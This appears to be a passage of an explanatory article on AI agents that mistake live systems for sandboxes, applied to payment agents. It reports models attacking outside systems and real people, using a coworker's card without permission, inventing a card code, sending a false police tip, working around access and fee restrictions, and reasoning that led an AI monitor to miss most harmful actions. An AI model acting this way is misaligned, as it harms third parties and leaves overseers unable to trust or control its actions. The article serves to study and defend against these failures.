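| A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A forceful note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks an agent to check the refund function, and the agent sees that the account is live. If it behaves like Opus 4.7, it may conclude that the owner wants it to run the check on real orders. The instruction "Do not refund any real order" could correct that mistake. Telling the agent that the account is live would not, because it already knows that.

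The third incident involved an unreleased research model, which lost access to its intended target and then attacked systems belonging to others. In replays, Anthropic's researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay began as the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When it began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model did so within ten turns only 40% of the time.

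A payment agent could have the same option. If a test refund fails because the order doesn't exist in the sandbox, an agent that can report "I can't complete this here" has less reason to look for a live key.

### From an honest mistake to biased reasoning

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and it called their belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. Even then, it wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal.

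In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because the claim relied on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The difference between 79% and 1% is strong evidence that the context distorted the model's judgment.

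It is less clear whether the model misled anyone knowingly. The researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the description suggested that something was real. One of these descriptions, from the Stripe checkout, mentioned a real page with a "Pay US$1.00" button. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign in the written reasoning that the model was aware of being dishonest.

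The two explanations lead to different advice about labels such as "sandbox". If the model made an honest mistake, the label was the problem, and an agent that trusts labels will act correctly once they are accurate. A company should then make sure that anything it calls a sandbox is closed off, and that a connection named "sandbox" does not contain a live key.

If the reasoning was biased, accurate labels are still necessary but may not be enough. An agent that needs a payment to finish its job can find a reason to disregard the word "live". It can also use the word "sandbox" as an excuse to treat real systems as simulated. Mythos 5 was right that the fictional company was simulated, but it wrongly concluded that everything else it could reach was simulated too. Similarly, an agent might start with test orders in the lamp shop's sandbox, visit a supplier's real website to restock, and pay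 with the owner's card because "this is a sandbox".

The evidence supports parts of both explanations. A false statement in the prompt started the mistake and a clear correction mostly ended it, which fits the first explanation. But many other clues that should have corrected the mistake did not, and even after the clear correction the model sometimes looked for another simulated target, which fits the second.

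### Cards in training

The closest evidence about payments comes from the training of Mythos 5, part of which was reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and an automated system rewards the results. Many of the practice websites are imitations, and a model is correct to describe those as simulated.

In one such task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had no card of its own, but it had access to a coworker's. It noted that using the card without clear permission could be financial misuse, then used it, reasoning that it was in a sandbox "anyway". In another task, it lacked a card's security code and made one up, saying it was in a simulation. Nobody lost money, but a model that learned this habit could repeat it when making a real purchase.

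In about 0.025% of the training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on an imitation website or application and justified it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in certain tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, some of which were flawed and could not be solved. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks. The behavior became less common during training, so the training did not obviously reward it. Still, the company suspects that so much practice in imitation environments may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

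### Reviewers who read the agent's reasons

An agent's mistaken belief can also mislead the software that supervises the agent. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behavior after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

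The reason an agent gives in an approval request can therefore reveal a mistake about the mode, but it can also do harm if the reviewer, human or AI, takes "this is only a test" as a fact. A reviewer should check the mode, the amount and the recipient before reading the explanation.

Supervision can also stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model that unexpectedly gets internet access or tries aggressively to leave its test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It was not built for payments, but a payment company could use a similar check when an agent that has used only test data sends its first live request.

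### A second incident, with internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for another capture-the-flag challenge. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and described that person as a "persona" in the exercise.

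In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how much information it would take to stop the model. In a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it what would happen if it continued.

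With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

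It is better to test a payment agent by giving it a refund task and watching which account it uses than by asking it, "Would you refund a real customer during a test?" These results suggest that a correct answer to that question is poor evidence of what the agent will do.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity tasks, and their replays were simulations, but their method shows how a mark can survive in an agent's notes without affecting its actions. A summary could also omit the mark, for instance by recording "refund function tested, continue with the remaining orders" without mentioning that the tests were in a sandbox.

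### Practice tasks on real websites

An agent can take real actions during a test without believing it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip through the police department's form.

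Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms. A list of forbidden actions can fail for payments in the same way. An agent told not to "make purchases" might still issue a refund or start a free trial that later charges a card.

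The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If a card payment were discovered that late, the shop could no longer cancel it for free.

Fortune also mentions a Claude model that submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models filed visa forms during tests. Developers who tell a shopping agent to stop at the pay button are likewise relying on it to stop, which they don't need to do if the card is inactive.

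In other cases in the October report, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. A spending limit would not have helped when the data had a fee, because the agent got it without paying. A seller has to enforce payment on the server rather than rely on the agent to stop at a price.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It rated their real-world impact as minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

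### When a model suspects a test

Models can also suspect a test when nobody has told them about one. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses its title term for an AI system's ability to detect that someone is testing it. It is easy to confuse a model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake with a suspicion that someone is checking its conduct. The first may lead it to take more risks, because it expects no real consequences, while the second may lead it to take fewer.

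Järviniemi and colleagues tested models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of samples, and it attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60%. Newer Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often and attacked far less. The researchers could not tell whether those models had become safer or just better at recognizing the test. In 89% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It still attempted the final step in 32% of samples.

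Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise produced similar results. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. A payment agent could likewise recognize that the lamp shop's account is live but assume that the customer is invented.

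UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The 100 scenarios give an example of how little a model's written reasoning may reveal. Mythos 5 rarely raised the idea of an alignment test while working, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model said in 45% of its answers that the exercise was at least partly such a test. It was an alignment test, so the figure does not show how often the model would wrongly identify a real job, such as handling refunds for a shop, as a test.

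An agent that wrongly suspects it is in a test can make either kind of payment error with real money. If it thinks a live account is a sandbox, it might refund $40 to see what happens. It might also enter a test card for an order the customer wants, as Mythos 5 did at the Stripe checkout, and treat the decline as a normal part of the test. If it believes someone is judging its caution, it might refuse a legitimate refund.

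A different problem arises when an agent correctly suspects that it is in a test. A Stripe sandbox has obvious signs, such as the 4242 card number and `livemode` set to false, so the agent has good reason to conclude that no money is at stake. It may then behave well because it expects someone to review the test, or be less careful than it would be with real customers. The seller learns whether the refund code works, but less about how the agent will treat real money.

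None of these studies measures how often an agent makes or withholds a real payment because it has misjudged whether the money is real. Researchers could study this fairly cheaply with stablecoins. They could give one group of agents a wallet with test tokens and another a wallet with a few real dollars, and have both buy one-cent reports from a server the researchers run. The real money would go to the researchers' own address, so they would lose little more than fees. They could then compare how many reports each group bought and what the agents wrote about the money, and check whether telling agents plainly that the dollars were real changed either.
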